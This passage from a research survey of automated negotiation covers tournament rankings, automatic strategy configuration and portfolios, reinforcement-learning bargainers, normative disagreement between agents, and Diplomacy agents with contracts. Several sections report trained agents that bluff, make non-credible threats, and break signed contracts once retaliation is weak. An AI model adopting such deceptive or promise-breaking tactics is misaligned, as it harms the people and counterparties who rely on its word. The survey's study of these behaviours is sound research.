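A tournament can measure performance very precisely against a fixed group of opponents. In the MIT competition, each finalist took part in 392 negotiations per task, and the researchers found that the rankings were stable after about 200. But this stability does not show how the agents would rank against a different group of opponents. Renting's smaller tournaments show that changing the group can alter the order even when the underlying scores stay the same.

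An average score treats every opponent as equally likely, which is a poor assumption once the results are public, because people will stop using agents that did badly. Renting's game of choosing agents deals with this problem, but it assumes that both principals know all the scores and choose perfectly. It also has two equilibria in which both principals choose the same agent with certainty. The calculation cannot show which one they would reach, and if a new agent entered, neither might remain an equilibrium.

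Renting looked for a better ranking method and found none convincing. Elo ratings, which are used in chess, assume that if one agent beats a second and the second beats a third, the first will usually beat the third. This often isn't true of bargaining agents. Nash averaging, which gives more weight to opponents that matter in equilibrium, works only for games of pure conflict. α-rank suits mixed-motive games, but its results varied too much with a parameter the analyst must choose.

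Tournament entrants are not a random sample of possible negotiators. Two Israeli institutions supplied 12 of the 19 agents in the 2022 tournament. Designers also build their agents to win the prize, and a prize for average utility rewards agents that exploit weak opponents. A tournament that counted only each agent's worst result against any opponent would attract different strategies.

Tournaments are most informative when the organisers change one thing and keep the rest fixed. Renting did this by erasing the agents' memories, which showed how much memory helped those agents in those scenarios. For a designer choosing an agent, the table of scores against each opponent is more useful than the final ranking, because the designer can weight each opponent by how often the agent is likely to meet it. At the depot, A's designer would need to find out from the companies A actually deals with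 whether more or fewer than 26% of the agents it will face are firm.

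## Selecting a strategy by algorithm

If no strategy is best against every opponent, an agent can carry several and choose between them according to the opponent and the problem. Computer scientists call this algorithm selection. Rice described the general problem in 1976, and programmers have since used algorithm selection for tasks such as solving logical formulas, where different programs are fastest on different formulas.

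Suppose that 30% of the agents that A's agent meets at the depot are firm and insist on S2, while the rest yield.

| A's strategy | Against a yielding opponent | Against a firm opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always firm | 190 | 0 | 133 |
| Always yielding | 160 | 85 | 137.5 |
| The better of the two each time | 190 | 85 | 158.5 |

Perfect selection is worth 21 more than always yielding, but a real selector makes mistakes. If A's agent misjudges 20% of each type, it averages 149.2. Always yielding becomes better only when the agent misjudges more than about 45% of each type. The earlier 26% threshold still applies, but A's agent can now estimate the chance of firmness for each opponent separately.

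### Tuning one strategy automatically

Designers set the parameters of most negotiating agents by trial and error. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (Renting, Hoos and Jonker, 2020) uses a search algorithm instead. Its "Dynamic Agent" has 13 adjustable parameters, and each combination of values, or configuration, is a different strategy. Three parameters control what the agent offers and four control what it accepts. The other six control how it searches for a suitable offer, which it has to do because some scenarios had as many as 400,000 possible outcomes.

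At time *t*, which runs from 0 to 1, the agent proposes the outcome ω with the highest value of

*F*(*t*)*u*(ω) + (1 − *F*(*t*))*g*(ω), where *F*(*t*) = δ(1 − *t*<sup>1/*e*</sup>).

Here *u* is the agent's own utility and *g* measures how well the outcome suits the opponent. The parameter δ sets the initial weight on the agent's own utility, and *e* determines when that weight falls, as in time-dependent strategies. The remaining bidding parameter selects one of five versions of *g*. One version is the opponent's estimated utility, and another favours outcomes about as good for the opponent as its own last offer.

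At the depot, suppose A's agent correctly estimates the opponent's utility, uses that estimate as *g*, and divides each firm's figures by that firm's maximum. It then proposes S6 when *F* is 0.9, S5 at 0.7, S4 at 0.5, S3 at 0.4 and S2 at 0.3.

The researchers trained the agent on 1,120 settings, each pairing one of 20 opponents with one of 56 bargaining problems. A negotiation could last 60 seconds, so testing a single configuration on every setting could take more than 18 hours, even on a fast computer. They therefore used SMAC, a general-purpose procedure that tests most configurations on only a few settings.

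SMAC records the utility that each configuration has obtained. It fits a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to these records to predict how untried configurations would do. It then compares the most promising ones with the current best. A challenger starts with one setting that the current best has already played. SMAC drops the challenger if its average utility is lower on the settings both have played. Otherwise, SMAC doubles the number of settings it adds next. A challenger that plays all of the current best's settings without being dropped becomes the new best, and its results improve the model's next predictions.

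Each search used 1,200 hours of computing, split into 300 parallel runs of four hours. In that time, the researchers could have tested only about 64 configurations on the full training set.

They then tested the configurations on 448 new settings, with 16 opponents and 28 problems. A configuration based on earlier literature averaged 0.563, and one the researchers tuned by hand averaged 0.763. Three SMAC searches produced configurations that averaged between 0.789 and 0.795. Three other searches, in which SMAC received no description of the opponents or problems, produced averages between 0.760 and 0.779. Automatic tuning therefore beat hand-tuning reliably only when SMAC had information about how the settings differed.

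The best strategy SMAC found makes almost no concessions in its own offers. By the formula above and the published parameters, the weight on the agent's own utility falls to half its initial value with about 0.04 seconds left, compared with 2 seconds in the hand-tuned configuration and 18 seconds in the one from the literature. The agent can still reach deals by accepting the other side's offers, because its acceptance rule becomes more lenient after 55.5 seconds.

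This agent won a tournament against 16 others, with an average utility of 0.795 compared with 0.756 for the runner-up, SimpleAgent. Renting and colleagues report the lead as 5.1%. When they ran the tournament without their agent, only 0.01% separated the top two. But five of the opponents were very simple programs, including one that never conceded and one that made random offers.

### Building strategies that complement each other

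A single tuned strategy is a compromise between all the settings in its training set. Earlier researchers had tried to avoid this compromise by choosing among existing ANAC agents. Ilany and Gal's program chose an agent based on the bargaining problem and ignored the opponent. It improved on using one agent but didn't win the competition. Kawata and Fujita's program learned which of seven agents did best against a given opponent, but only by repeating the same negotiation 100 times, and what it learned didn't carry over to new problems.

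Renting and colleagues (2022) argued that existing agents also make a poor portfolio, because some may be worse than others in every setting and all may fail in the same setting. The researchers therefore used the Dynamic Agent to create strategies that complemented each other.

One method is to cluster settings with similar characteristics and tune a strategy for each cluster. Renting and colleagues rejected this because a person would have to decide how to form the clusters, with little idea of how the choice would affect results. Settings that look alike can also require different strategies.

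They used a procedure called Hydra instead. Hydra first runs SMAC to find the strategy with the best average over all settings. It then runs SMAC again on the same settings, but now a candidate's score in each setting is the higher of its own result and the result of the strategy the current selector would choose. Doing badly where the portfolio already does well therefore doesn't lower a candidate's score. Hydra adds the best candidate to the portfolio, retrains the selector and repeats the process.

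At the depot, always yielding has the higher average, so Hydra adds it to the portfolio first. Suppose Hydra then compares the firm strategy with an all-rounder that gets 162 against yielding opponents and 75 against firm ones. Alone, the all-rounder averages 135.9 and the firm strategy 133. But Hydra adds the firm strategy because, with perfect selection, it raises the portfolio's average from 137.5 to 158.5, while the all-rounder would raise it only to 138.9.

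### Choosing from the portfolio

The selector needs a description of each setting. Six numbers describe the bargaining problem:

- the number of issues
- the average number of options per issue
- the number of possible outcomes
- how unequal the weights of the issues are
- the average utility of all outcomes to the agent
- how widely that utility varies

Four measurements describe how an opponent has behaved: how long it took to reach agreement, how far it conceded at most and on average, and how well a standard strategy did against it. The agent stores the average of each measurement and how much it varies between encounters.

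To compare concessions across problems, the agent divides what the opponent has given up by what the opponent would give up by accepting the agent's favourite outcome. At the depot, B would lose 80 by moving from S1 to S6. If B's lowest demand was S3, it has given up 30, and its concession rate is 30/80, or 0.375. In a real negotiation, the agent must estimate these figures with its opponent model.

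A program called AutoFolio builds the selector. It receives the result of every strategy in every training setting, tries many standard prediction methods, and uses SMAC to choose a method and its parameters. AutoFolio normally checks a selector by holding back a random tenth of the settings. This check is too easy for bargaining, because the opponents and problems in the held-back settings also appear in the rest. Renting therefore divided the opponents and the problems into four groups each. Each check held back the settings that paired one opponent group with one problem group, and trained the selector only on settings that involved neither group, which left 9/16 of the data.

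The agent has no information about an opponent when they first meet, so for the first two encounters it uses the strategy with the best overall average in training and records how the opponent behaves. From the third encounter on, AutoFolio's selector chooses the strategy.

### How much selection gained

The next table compares AutoFolio's selector with perfect selection, which the researchers calculated by trying every strategy in every setting. For this comparison, they gave the selector descriptions of the test opponents in advance.

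| Strategies in portfolio | Training: perfect | Training: selector | Test: perfect | Test: selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| 2 | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.824 | 0.785 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.869 | 0.832 | 0.776 |
| 4 | 0.879 | 0.868 | 0.840 | 0.784 |

Most of the possible gain came from adding a second strategy. With three strategies, the selector achieved 90% of the possible gain in training but only 38% on new opponents and problems. Recognising which strategy works best in a new setting was therefore a bigger obstacle than finding good strategies. Renting and colleagues used three strategies in the tournament because the fourth had not helped in training.

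The tournament included 14 agents from ANAC 2017 and two older ones, MetaAgent and MetaAgent2013. Every pair of agents met ten times on each of 28 problems, for 38,080 negotiations in total. The Dynamic Agent's opponents could also learn, so the researchers let each of them meet it once beforehand and then erased the Dynamic Agent's memory.

The Dynamic Agent won with an average utility of 0.788, and MetaAgent came second with 0.752. Renting and colleagues report a lead of 5.6%, but these averages give about 4.8%. Chance differences between negotiations are unlikely to explain the lead (one-tailed t-test, *p* = 0.0022). However, the researchers report only one portfolio, so it is unclear how much the result would vary if Hydra built another. One of the 14 scenarios behind the test problems is also listed as a training scenario, although a single scenario could hardly account for the whole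 lead.

The selector scored higher in the tournament than the 0.776 it had averaged with descriptions prepared in advance. The reason is unclear, but the difference suggests that procedural details can change these averages by about 0.01.

The Dynamic Agent averaged 0.742 with only its first strategy, so selection raised its payoff by 6.2%. This slightly overstates the benefit, because the third strategy alone averaged 0.754 on the test settings, and the gain over that was about 4.5%. However, the researchers could not have known in advance that the third strategy would do better, since it had done worse than the first in training.

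MetaAgent and MetaAgent2013, which came second and third, also choose among strategies by algorithm. This fits the idea that selection helps, but they may instead have done well because their designers built them for two-party bargaining, as in this tournament, while the 2017 agents came from a competition in which three agents bargained together.

### Learning one policy for problems of different sizes

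SMAC and Hydra can find only strategies that the Dynamic Agent's 13 parameters allow. Reinforcement learning is less restricted. The agent's neural network starts by making more or less random choices, and a training algorithm then increases the probability of choices that led to high rewards. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy.

Bargaining problems vary in size, but an ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so a network built for six schedules has no output for a seventh. Earlier researchers either trained a network for only one problem or had it choose a target utility and used other code to find a matching offer. Renting, Moerland and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single policy to handle problems of different sizes and choose the offers itself.

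They represented each problem as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Every option is a point connected to its issue, and every issue is connected to one central point. An option's point holds five numbers: how much the agent values the option, whether it was in each side's last offer, and how often each side has proposed it. Each issue's point holds its number of options and its weight, and the central point holds the number of issues and the time elapsed.

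The network updates each point using information from its neighbours, and repeats this four times. It then uses the same formula for every option to calculate how likely the agent is to propose it, so adding options doesn't require a larger network. It uses the central point to decide whether to accept the opponent's offer. Four issues with five options each make 625 possible outcomes, but the network has to score only 20 options.

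The researchers trained the policy ten times from different random starting points and tested each version in 1,000 negotiations. On one fixed problem, it did about as well as an earlier method designed for fixed problems. On randomly generated problems it had never seen, it did well against four simple opponents. Three of these conceded according to how much time had passed, and the fourth made random offers and accepted any offer worth more than 0.6.

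The policy did much worse when the researchers added agents from ANAC 2022 to both training and testing. Its payoffs fell against every opponent, including the four simple ones it had previously handled well. Renting and colleagues think the policy could not tell opponents apart, because it received only each side's last offer and the frequencies of past offers. If so, it had to treat a stubborn competition agent and an easy opponent in much the same way, which is the problem a selector is meant to solve.

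They also note that many competition agents play a game of chicken, holding out until just before the deadline. To succeed against them, a policy has to make a long series of nearly useless offers before it can make a good one, and it rarely discovers such sequences by trial and error. The researchers suggest that discouraging games of chicken might be more useful than teaching agents to win them.

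### Designer bias and complexity

In his 2025 dissertation, Renting rated these methods on human-induced bias, meaning how far a designer's assumptions limit the strategies a method can find, and on conceptual complexity, meaning how many separate techniques it combines. He calls the ratings subjective.

| Method | Human-induced bias | Conceptual complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Manual design | High | Low |
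| Automated configuration | Medium-low or medium-high | Medium-high or medium-low |
| Portfolio with selector | Medium-high | High |
| Reinforcement learning | Low | Medium-low |

(For automated configuration, the dissertation's own table gives the first rating in each cell and its text gives the second.)

Renting favours reinforcement learning because it treats the whole negotiation as one learning problem. He expects his own work on configuration and portfolios to be hard to extend because it combines so many techniques. He notes that computer vision also improved when researchers stopped designing features by hand. However, the learned policy struggled against competition agents while the portfolio beat them, although the two studies used different opponents. He suggests giving the network the full history of offers so it can learn to recognise opponents. He also accepts that people may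 find the resulting strategies hard to interpret.

### Dependence on the training opponents

All three methods depend on the opponents used in training. The procedure that produced the winner of the 2020 tournament also produced the first strategy in the 2022 portfolio, and Renting and colleagues consider the two agents comparable. They scored almost the same in training, 0.815 and 0.816. The 2020 agent won its tournament with an average of 0.795, but the 2022 strategy averaged 0.742 in a tournament with different opponents, which would have put it around third place. The winners' leads in the two tournaments are therefore not directly comparable.

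Renting and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a training set that represents the real application well. Renting doubts that the field makes much progress by designing agents to beat earlier winners and then adding them to the test set. He thinks each new agent is only specialised for the latest group of opponents. He recommends working on a specific application, such as scheduling meetings, where the task helps determine what counts as success.

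Opponents may also adapt to the selector. Suppose B's principal learns that A's agent yields to firm opponents and is firm with yielding ones. B gets 35 if its agent yields and 85 if it insists on S2, so B will make its agent firm. A will then get 85 every time instead of the 158.5 it averaged when the mix of opponents was fixed. An agent that always yields would have the same weakness, but an irrevocably firm one would not, because B would do better to yield to it.

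Renting and colleagues say that their method has no safeguard to detect when an opponent is exploiting it. The 2022 agent also updates its description of an opponent only when using its first strategy, so it would not record an opponent behaving differently against the others. The tournament could not test this fully, because the designers of the other agents had never seen the Dynamic Agent and could not prepare for it. Renting proposes training agents against copies of themselves, which would remove the need for a fixed set of opponents.

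Retraining whenever opponents change would also take time. The four searches behind the portfolio used 4,800 hours of computing, equivalent to 200 days on one processor core. Much of that time was spent in negotiations with a 60-second deadline, so faster hardware would not shorten it much. A deadline measured in rounds, like the 40-round limit in the reinforcement learning study, would avoid that problem. Renting and colleagues also worry that people with more resources will build better negotiators and so gain still more.

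### Own payoff and joint gains

All of these agents learned to maximise their own payoff, which doesn't necessarily harm the other side. In the 2022 tournament, switching from one strategy to the portfolio raised the agent's own average utility and also raised its opponents', from 0.560 to 0.627. It also halved the average distance between the results and the nearest efficient outcome. Even so, five agents in the tournament achieved a higher combined utility than the winner. The best of them, Mamenchis, achieved 1.498, compared with the winner's 1.414, but its own share was only 0.636.

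Renting considers the lack of cooperation a weakness of the field. Competitions reward individual payoff, and software can bargain more aggressively than most people would be comfortable doing. But he notes that others can exploit an agent that simply maximises the combined payoff. He suggests giving agents ways to reciprocate cooperation, and perhaps excluding agents that others have found uncooperative.

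He also proposes rewarding an agent in training for the combined utility of both sides. This is possible in a simulation because the trainer knows both utility functions, but, as with the utilitarian rule, the result would depend on how each designer scaled the utilities.

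## Agents trained in simulated games

Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to train agents that bargain in simulated games. Because the researchers set every payoff, know both sides' private values, and can rerun a game with one rule changed, they can isolate why a certain kind of bargaining fails.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced a task that many later studies reused. Two players divide a pool of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which total 10 for the whole pool. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so the players cannot both score 10. They bargain by typing messages. When one of them declares a deal, each separately records who gets what, and both score 0 if the records differ. After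 ten turns they may stop without a deal, in which case both score 0.

The researchers paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to hold 5,808 of these conversations. They reached agreement 80% of the time and scored 6.0 points on average. A neural network trained to imitate them wrote fluent messages but compromised too readily, so the researchers tried two ways to raise its score.

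One method was reinforcement learning, with a fixed copy of the imitator as the agent's partner. The copy had to stay fixed because the agents' language drifted away from human language when both kept learning. The other was to plan ahead. Before each message, the agent drafted ten candidates, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the candidate with the best average result.

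| Agent | Score against imitator | Score against people | People's score | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning ahead | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

(Conversations without a deal count as 0.)

Lewis and colleagues conclude that agents that pursue points outperform imitators in talks with people, but this depends partly on leaving out the talks that failed. In talks that ended in a deal, the agent that combined reinforcement learning with planning ahead averaged 8.0 points and the imitator 6.2. With failed talks included, that agent scored slightly lower than the imitator, and the people it bargained with scored 1.6 points lower than the imitator's partners. Only planning ahead without reinforcement learning raised the agent's overall score. The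 agents that pursued points tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked well on the imitator, but people often preferred 0 points to giving in.

The agents also learned to bluff without being designed to. In one conversation with a person, the agent valued only the two hats, at 5 points each. It first asked for the hats and all four books and offered the person the ball. When the person refused, it gave up the books, which were worth nothing to it, and got both hats, for 10 points to the person's 6. This deal has the largest product of the two scores, so an honest agent following Nash's rule would have proposed it too. The bluff may have made the demand for both hats easier to accept, but it didn't produce an unusually one-sided result.

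Later work often left out language and studied only the offers. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained agents against opponents that conceded as time passed, tit-for-tat opponents and copies of themselves. The agents learned to exploit the time-based opponents. They learned to cooperate with opponents that responded to their behaviour, and sometimes obtained a fairer split from them through threats that are not credible under subgame-perfect equilibrium.

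### Building a game out of trained policies

Researchers cannot work out the best response to a neural network on paper, so they use simulation. In empirical game-theoretic analysis, they take a set of policies, have each pair bargain many times, and record the average payoffs in a table. They then analyse the table as a small game in which each side's only decision is which policy to use. Renting's game, in which principals chose from 19 tournament agents, is an example.

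The table can also grow, as in policy-space response oracles, a method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. The method starts with one policy per side. In each round it picks a mix of the existing opponents, trains a new policy to do as well as possible against that mix, and adds the new policy to the table. A Nash equilibrium of the current table is the obvious mix to train against, but the new policy may then become too specialised in beating the few opponents that the equilibrium includes.

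Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, proposed stopping the search for an equilibrium early, while the players could still gain a little by switching. They tested this on the item-division task with up to ten rounds of offers and payoffs that shrank by 10% a round. Using five ways of choosing the training mix, they built five sets of tables. They then calculated the two sides' combined payoff in each table under five solution concepts, which are different rules for deciding how the policies in a table will be played:

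- the pair of policies with the highest combined payoff
- a Nash equilibrium
- an equal chance of every policy
- two kinds of correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a pair of policies at random and neither side would gain by deciding beforehand to ignore the mediator

The choice of solution concept matters because each concept weights the entries in the table differently. In the binding game at the depot, for example, each side has a firm and a yielding policy. The best pair of policies has a combined payoff of 225. The average is 154.5 if each policy is equally likely, about 193 in the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, and 170 in the equilibrium where only B is firm. All four figures describe the same agents, so anyone who reports that a training method produces more cooperative negotiators has to say which concept the comparison uses.

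In Wang and Wellman's test, stopping early gave the highest combined payoff under all five concepts, which is more convincing than a lead under only one. However, each figure is an average of only five runs, and a combined payoff does not show how the sides divided it. The researchers also noticed that training against a solution may not be the best way to approximate it. For example, training against the correlated equilibrium with the highest combined payoff did not produce the tables in which that equilibrium was worth most.

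As with Renting's table, an equilibrium might not hold once a new policy is added. In a simplified form of poker, Wang and Wellman could measure how much a player would gain by switching to any strategy, whether or not it was in the table. Players had more to gain by switching away from exact equilibria of the table than from Wang and Wellman's rougher solutions.

### Trained agents against people

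In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to the item-division task without human data. Their agents exchanged proposed splits instead of messages. Before each move, an agent used a neural network to guess the other side's private values, updated its estimate of which trained policy it was facing, and then searched through possible continuations.

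Li and colleagues trained more than 100 such agents and chose four based on their results against other agents: the two that earned the most, the one with the highest combined payoff, and the one with the least inequality. They added a fifth that had learned by playing against itself. People then played against all five for real money.

| Agent | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-trained | 6.50 | 5.86 |
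| Competitive 1 | 5.49 | 5.14 |
| Competitive 2 | 5.54 | 6.00 |
| Cooperative | 6.17 | 6.71 |
| Fair | 5.98 | 7.39 |

When two people played each other, they averaged 6.93 each. Only the fair agent's games had a combined payoff comparable to that.

Agents' results against other agents were a poor predictor of their results against people. The two competitive agents were chosen because they earned the most against other agents, but they earned the least against people. People finished 1.4 points ahead of the fair agent, which the researchers had chosen for producing equal results, while the gap with the cooperative agent was 0.5 points. The fair and cooperative agents both searched for moves with a high product of the two sides' payoffs, as Nash's rule would suggest.

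Nash's rule can also be used to choose the mix of opponents an agent trains against. In Colored Trails, a three-player game of trading coloured chips, five of the six methods that came closest to the Pareto frontier were based on this rule. But all the agents that Li and colleagues selected for the trial with people had trained against mixes chosen in other ways.

People reached a deal with these agents in 96% of games, compared with 57% for the 2017 agent that bargained hardest. Better agents probably explain only part of the difference, because people also agreed with each other more often in this study (99.8% of games) than in the earlier one (80%). Structured offers, or paying people for every point, probably made agreement easier for everyone.

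### Agents that cooperate only with their own kind

Two companies may train their negotiating agents separately, so that the agents first meet when real interests are at stake. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies normative disagreement between such agents, which occurs when they have learned reasonable but different ideas of a good agreement.

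A simple example is an asymmetric version of a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two players want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Three familiar bargaining rules lead to different outcomes here. Maximizing the total payoff leads to Bach, and maximizing the worse-off player's payoff leads to Stravinsky. Maximizing the product of the payoffs leads to choosing the concert by a coin toss that both players can see, which gives them expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5.

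In the symmetric version, where the payoffs are (3, 2) and (2, 3), a fair coin toss is compatible with every impartial rule. Normative disagreement is therefore mainly a problem in asymmetric games. Researchers had mostly studied cooperation in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, which have only one obvious way to cooperate, so the problem seldom arose.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two methods. The first is a form of tit-for-tat in which the designer picks a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for both players together. The agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises this score and a punishment policy that it uses when it detects that its partner has defected. In the second method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), each agent adjusts its policy while accounting for how the change will affect what the other learns. LOLA needs no welfare function.

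In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and another game with one obvious form of cooperation, agents from separate training runs generally cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did somewhat worse, and those with different welfare functions did much worse. LOLA agents could fail even though their designers had chosen no conflicting principles. Some training runs of the concert game ended with both players choosing Bach and others with both choosing Stravinsky, so agents from different runs often chose different concerts.

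In the other asymmetric game, two players collect coins on a grid. They must reach a cooperation coin together to pick it up, and each player can pick up only disagreement coins of their own colour. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff, but one player benefits more. Under a welfare function that penalises inequality, the other player should therefore sometimes take a disagreement coin. In the table below, 0 means cooperation failed completely, and 1 means the result was ideal under at least one of the two welfare functions.

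| First agent's aim | Second agent: highest total | Second agent: less inequality | Second agent: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with the same two principles scored 0.12 in one assignment of roles and 0.92 when the roles were swapped. Stastny and colleagues don't discuss this difference, but the rules of the game suggest a reason. If the player who gains less from cooperation coins wants more equality, it takes disagreement coins, which its partner mistakes for defection and punishes. If the player who gains more wants more equality, it would tolerate its partner taking those coins, but its partner never does, so no punishment follows.

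The depot works the same way. If A's agent wants to maximise the total and B's wants equal gains, A's agent demands S5 and B's demands S2. If the agents swap principles, each proposes the schedule that suits the other side, and either can accept at once. Different ideas of fairness are most harmful when each agent's idea favours its own side. This may be the usual case, since principals tend to be persuaded by ideas that favour them.

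These losses were measured in agents that had learned roughly what the researchers intended. In the concert game, the researchers discarded tit-for-tat agents that were meant to seek the highest total but learned the equal outcome instead. In the coin game, they discarded LOLA runs in which neither agent became competent at collecting coins. Nearly all the remaining LOLA agents settled on fairly equal outcomes, so that part of the experiment hardly tested what happens when agents' principles conflict. The tit-for-tat agents also knew each other's payoffs exactly, which real negotiators usually don't.

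The experiments show how normative disagreement causes failure, but not how common such disagreement will be among agents built on language models. Stastny and colleagues' agents started with no conventions, while language models learn from large and overlapping collections of human writing, which could give them a shared idea of fairness by default. Their ideas of fairness might also vary with the model or the prompt, so the question can only be settled by testing the models themselves.

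### Policies that can change norms

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues proposed norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. In their version of tit-for-tat, an agent has a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one, and starts by following one of them. If its partner appears to be following another function from the set, the agent picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions. In the concert game, two such agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common. In the worst pairing of the coin game, making the second agent norm-adaptive raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the first norm-adaptive raised it to 0.91.

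A flexible agent gives in to a rigid one, however. If player 1 in the concert game accepts only Bach and player 2 accepts either composer, they always end up with Bach. If both are flexible and pick at random until they match, they end up with each composer half the time. Ignoring the rounds lost along the way, the average payoffs are:

| | Player 2 flexible | Player 2 accepts only Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
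| Player 1 flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 accepts only Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The principals are again playing Chicken when they decide how flexible to make their agents. In the equilibrium where they choose at random, each makes its agent rigid a third of the time, and the agents fail to coordinate one time in nine.

Stastny and colleagues argue that the trade-off is general. Suppose two agents meet, each from a pair in equilibrium under its own norm. Neither can get more than it would by switching to the other's norm, because otherwise the other's norm would not have been an equilibrium. In the concert game, this limits player 1's payoff to 2 and player 2's to 1, even with perfect communication. A policy that does better against unfamiliar norms must give up its equilibrium, and an opponent can then exploit it. Agents that insist on their own norms may get far less than the limit,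 as the zeros in the table show.

An agent could reduce its exposure by giving more weight to the norms it prefers when it picks again, but if both agents do this, they will take longer to agree. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss the principles themselves, such as which axioms behind the bargaining solutions they accept.

### Contracts and broken promises in Diplomacy

Agents that reach an agreement may still break it. The board game Diplomacy, in which seven players fight for control of Europe, is well suited to studying this problem. A unit often needs support from another to advance, so players discuss joint plans before each turn. But they all move at the same time, and the rules don't require anyone to keep a promise.

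Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, started with agents that could play but not communicate, trained first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. The researchers added a way for pairs of agents to sign contracts covering the next turn. Under one protocol, the only contract available was peace, a mutual promise not to attack. Under the other, a contract specified every move both sides would make.

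A player can have 10<sup>21</sup> or more legal combinations of moves in a turn, so an agent cannot examine every contract. Instead it samples promising moves for both sides, pairs them up, and simulates the next turn under each pair. A neural network estimates each side's chance of winning from the resulting position. The agent then proposes the contract that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal, which is Nash's rule.

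The hard part is estimating what happens without a deal, because either side could sign with another player. Suppose player 1 has a 20% chance of winning without a deal and player 2 has 10%. Contract X would raise these to 26% and 13%, and contract Y to 23% and 15%. The agent proposes the contract with the larger product of gains, which is X (6 × 3 = 18, against 3 × 5 = 15 for Y). If player 2 could reach 12% by signing with a third player, its gain from each contract shrinks by 2 points. The products become 6 for X and 9 for Y, so the agent proposes Y instead. Kramár and colleagues' agents simulate these rival deals repeatedly and adjust the no-deal estimates each time.

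As long as contracts were binding, they helped agents win. Agents that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents in the same game, and agents that could only agree on peace won up to 1.56 times as often. The advantage grew with the number of other agents that could sign contracts.

The researchers then let agents break their contracts. One type, the conditional deviator, signed a contract and then chose the best move for itself, assuming that its partner would keep the contract. These agents won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts. Another type disregarded the contracts it had signed and played as usual, and it also did clearly better than the agents that kept theirs.

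Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents refused all further contracts with a player that had broken one. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and in some games removed it. Other agents sanctioned the deviator by choosing moves for the rest of the game that maximised their own chance of winning minus the deviator's. When most players imposed sanctions, conditional deviators won less often than the players they had cheated.

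To test whether a more careful cheat could still profit, the researchers tuned a deviator against six sanctioning agents. It kept its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and its opponents were too weak to retaliate effectively. The best version kept 99.8% of its contracts under the peace protocol and won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents. In the games where it broke a contract, it waited until turn 82 on average, and those games lasted about 101 turns. It won 53% of them, but it would probably have won many without breaking a contract, since it did so only when its opponents were weak.

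Sanctions therefore made agreements reliable for most of the game, but the agent was no more honest and kept its word only as long as retaliation was a serious threat. Sanctions also relied on every player seeing all the moves, so that a victim knew at once who had broken a contract. A breach would be harder to identify at the depot, where a firm whose trucks arrive early could blame the traffic.

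Punishment also disadvantages the agent that carries it out. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was only close to an equilibrium, so agents that kept learning might stop punishing or start breaking contracts themselves. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation system, could make cooperation more stable. Their agents had little room to adapt, because the researchers kept the underlying playing skills fixed and allowed contracts between only two players for one turn at a time.

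Cicero, which Meta presented in the same year, played Diplomacy with people and negotiated in ordinary language. *AI Moral Enhancement* reports that it combined a dialogue module with a strategic reasoning module and reached human-level performance. A language model generated its messages, and researchers have since tested language models as negotiators without a separate strategy module.

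## Language models in controlled bargaining tests

The MIT competition ranked prompts against one another. Other researchers have asked how close a language model comes to the best result it could have achieved. If they set both sides' true values themselves, they can calculate that best result and also detect deals that came late or lost one side money.

In two early studies from 2024, language models bargained with one another. Bianchi and colleagues built NegotiationArena, a platform for testing models in several kinds of bargaining scenario. Abdelnabi and colleagues put models into games with several parties, some of them cooperative and others greedy or hostile. According to Bergemann and colleagues, models on NegotiationArena used much the same tactics whatever the context, and models in the multi-party games behaved inconsistently in repeated play. Because every party in both studies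 was a model, a poor result could be due to any of the models involved.

### Agreement without efficiency

In the supply-chain game that Liang and Xu used, a seller makes goods for 30 a unit and a buyer resells them for 60. They negotiate a contract that fixes a quantity and a total payment. Demand averages 80 units in some negotiations and 40 in others. The buyer knows which average applies, while the seller considers the two equally likely. They take turns making offers, accompanied by messages, for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

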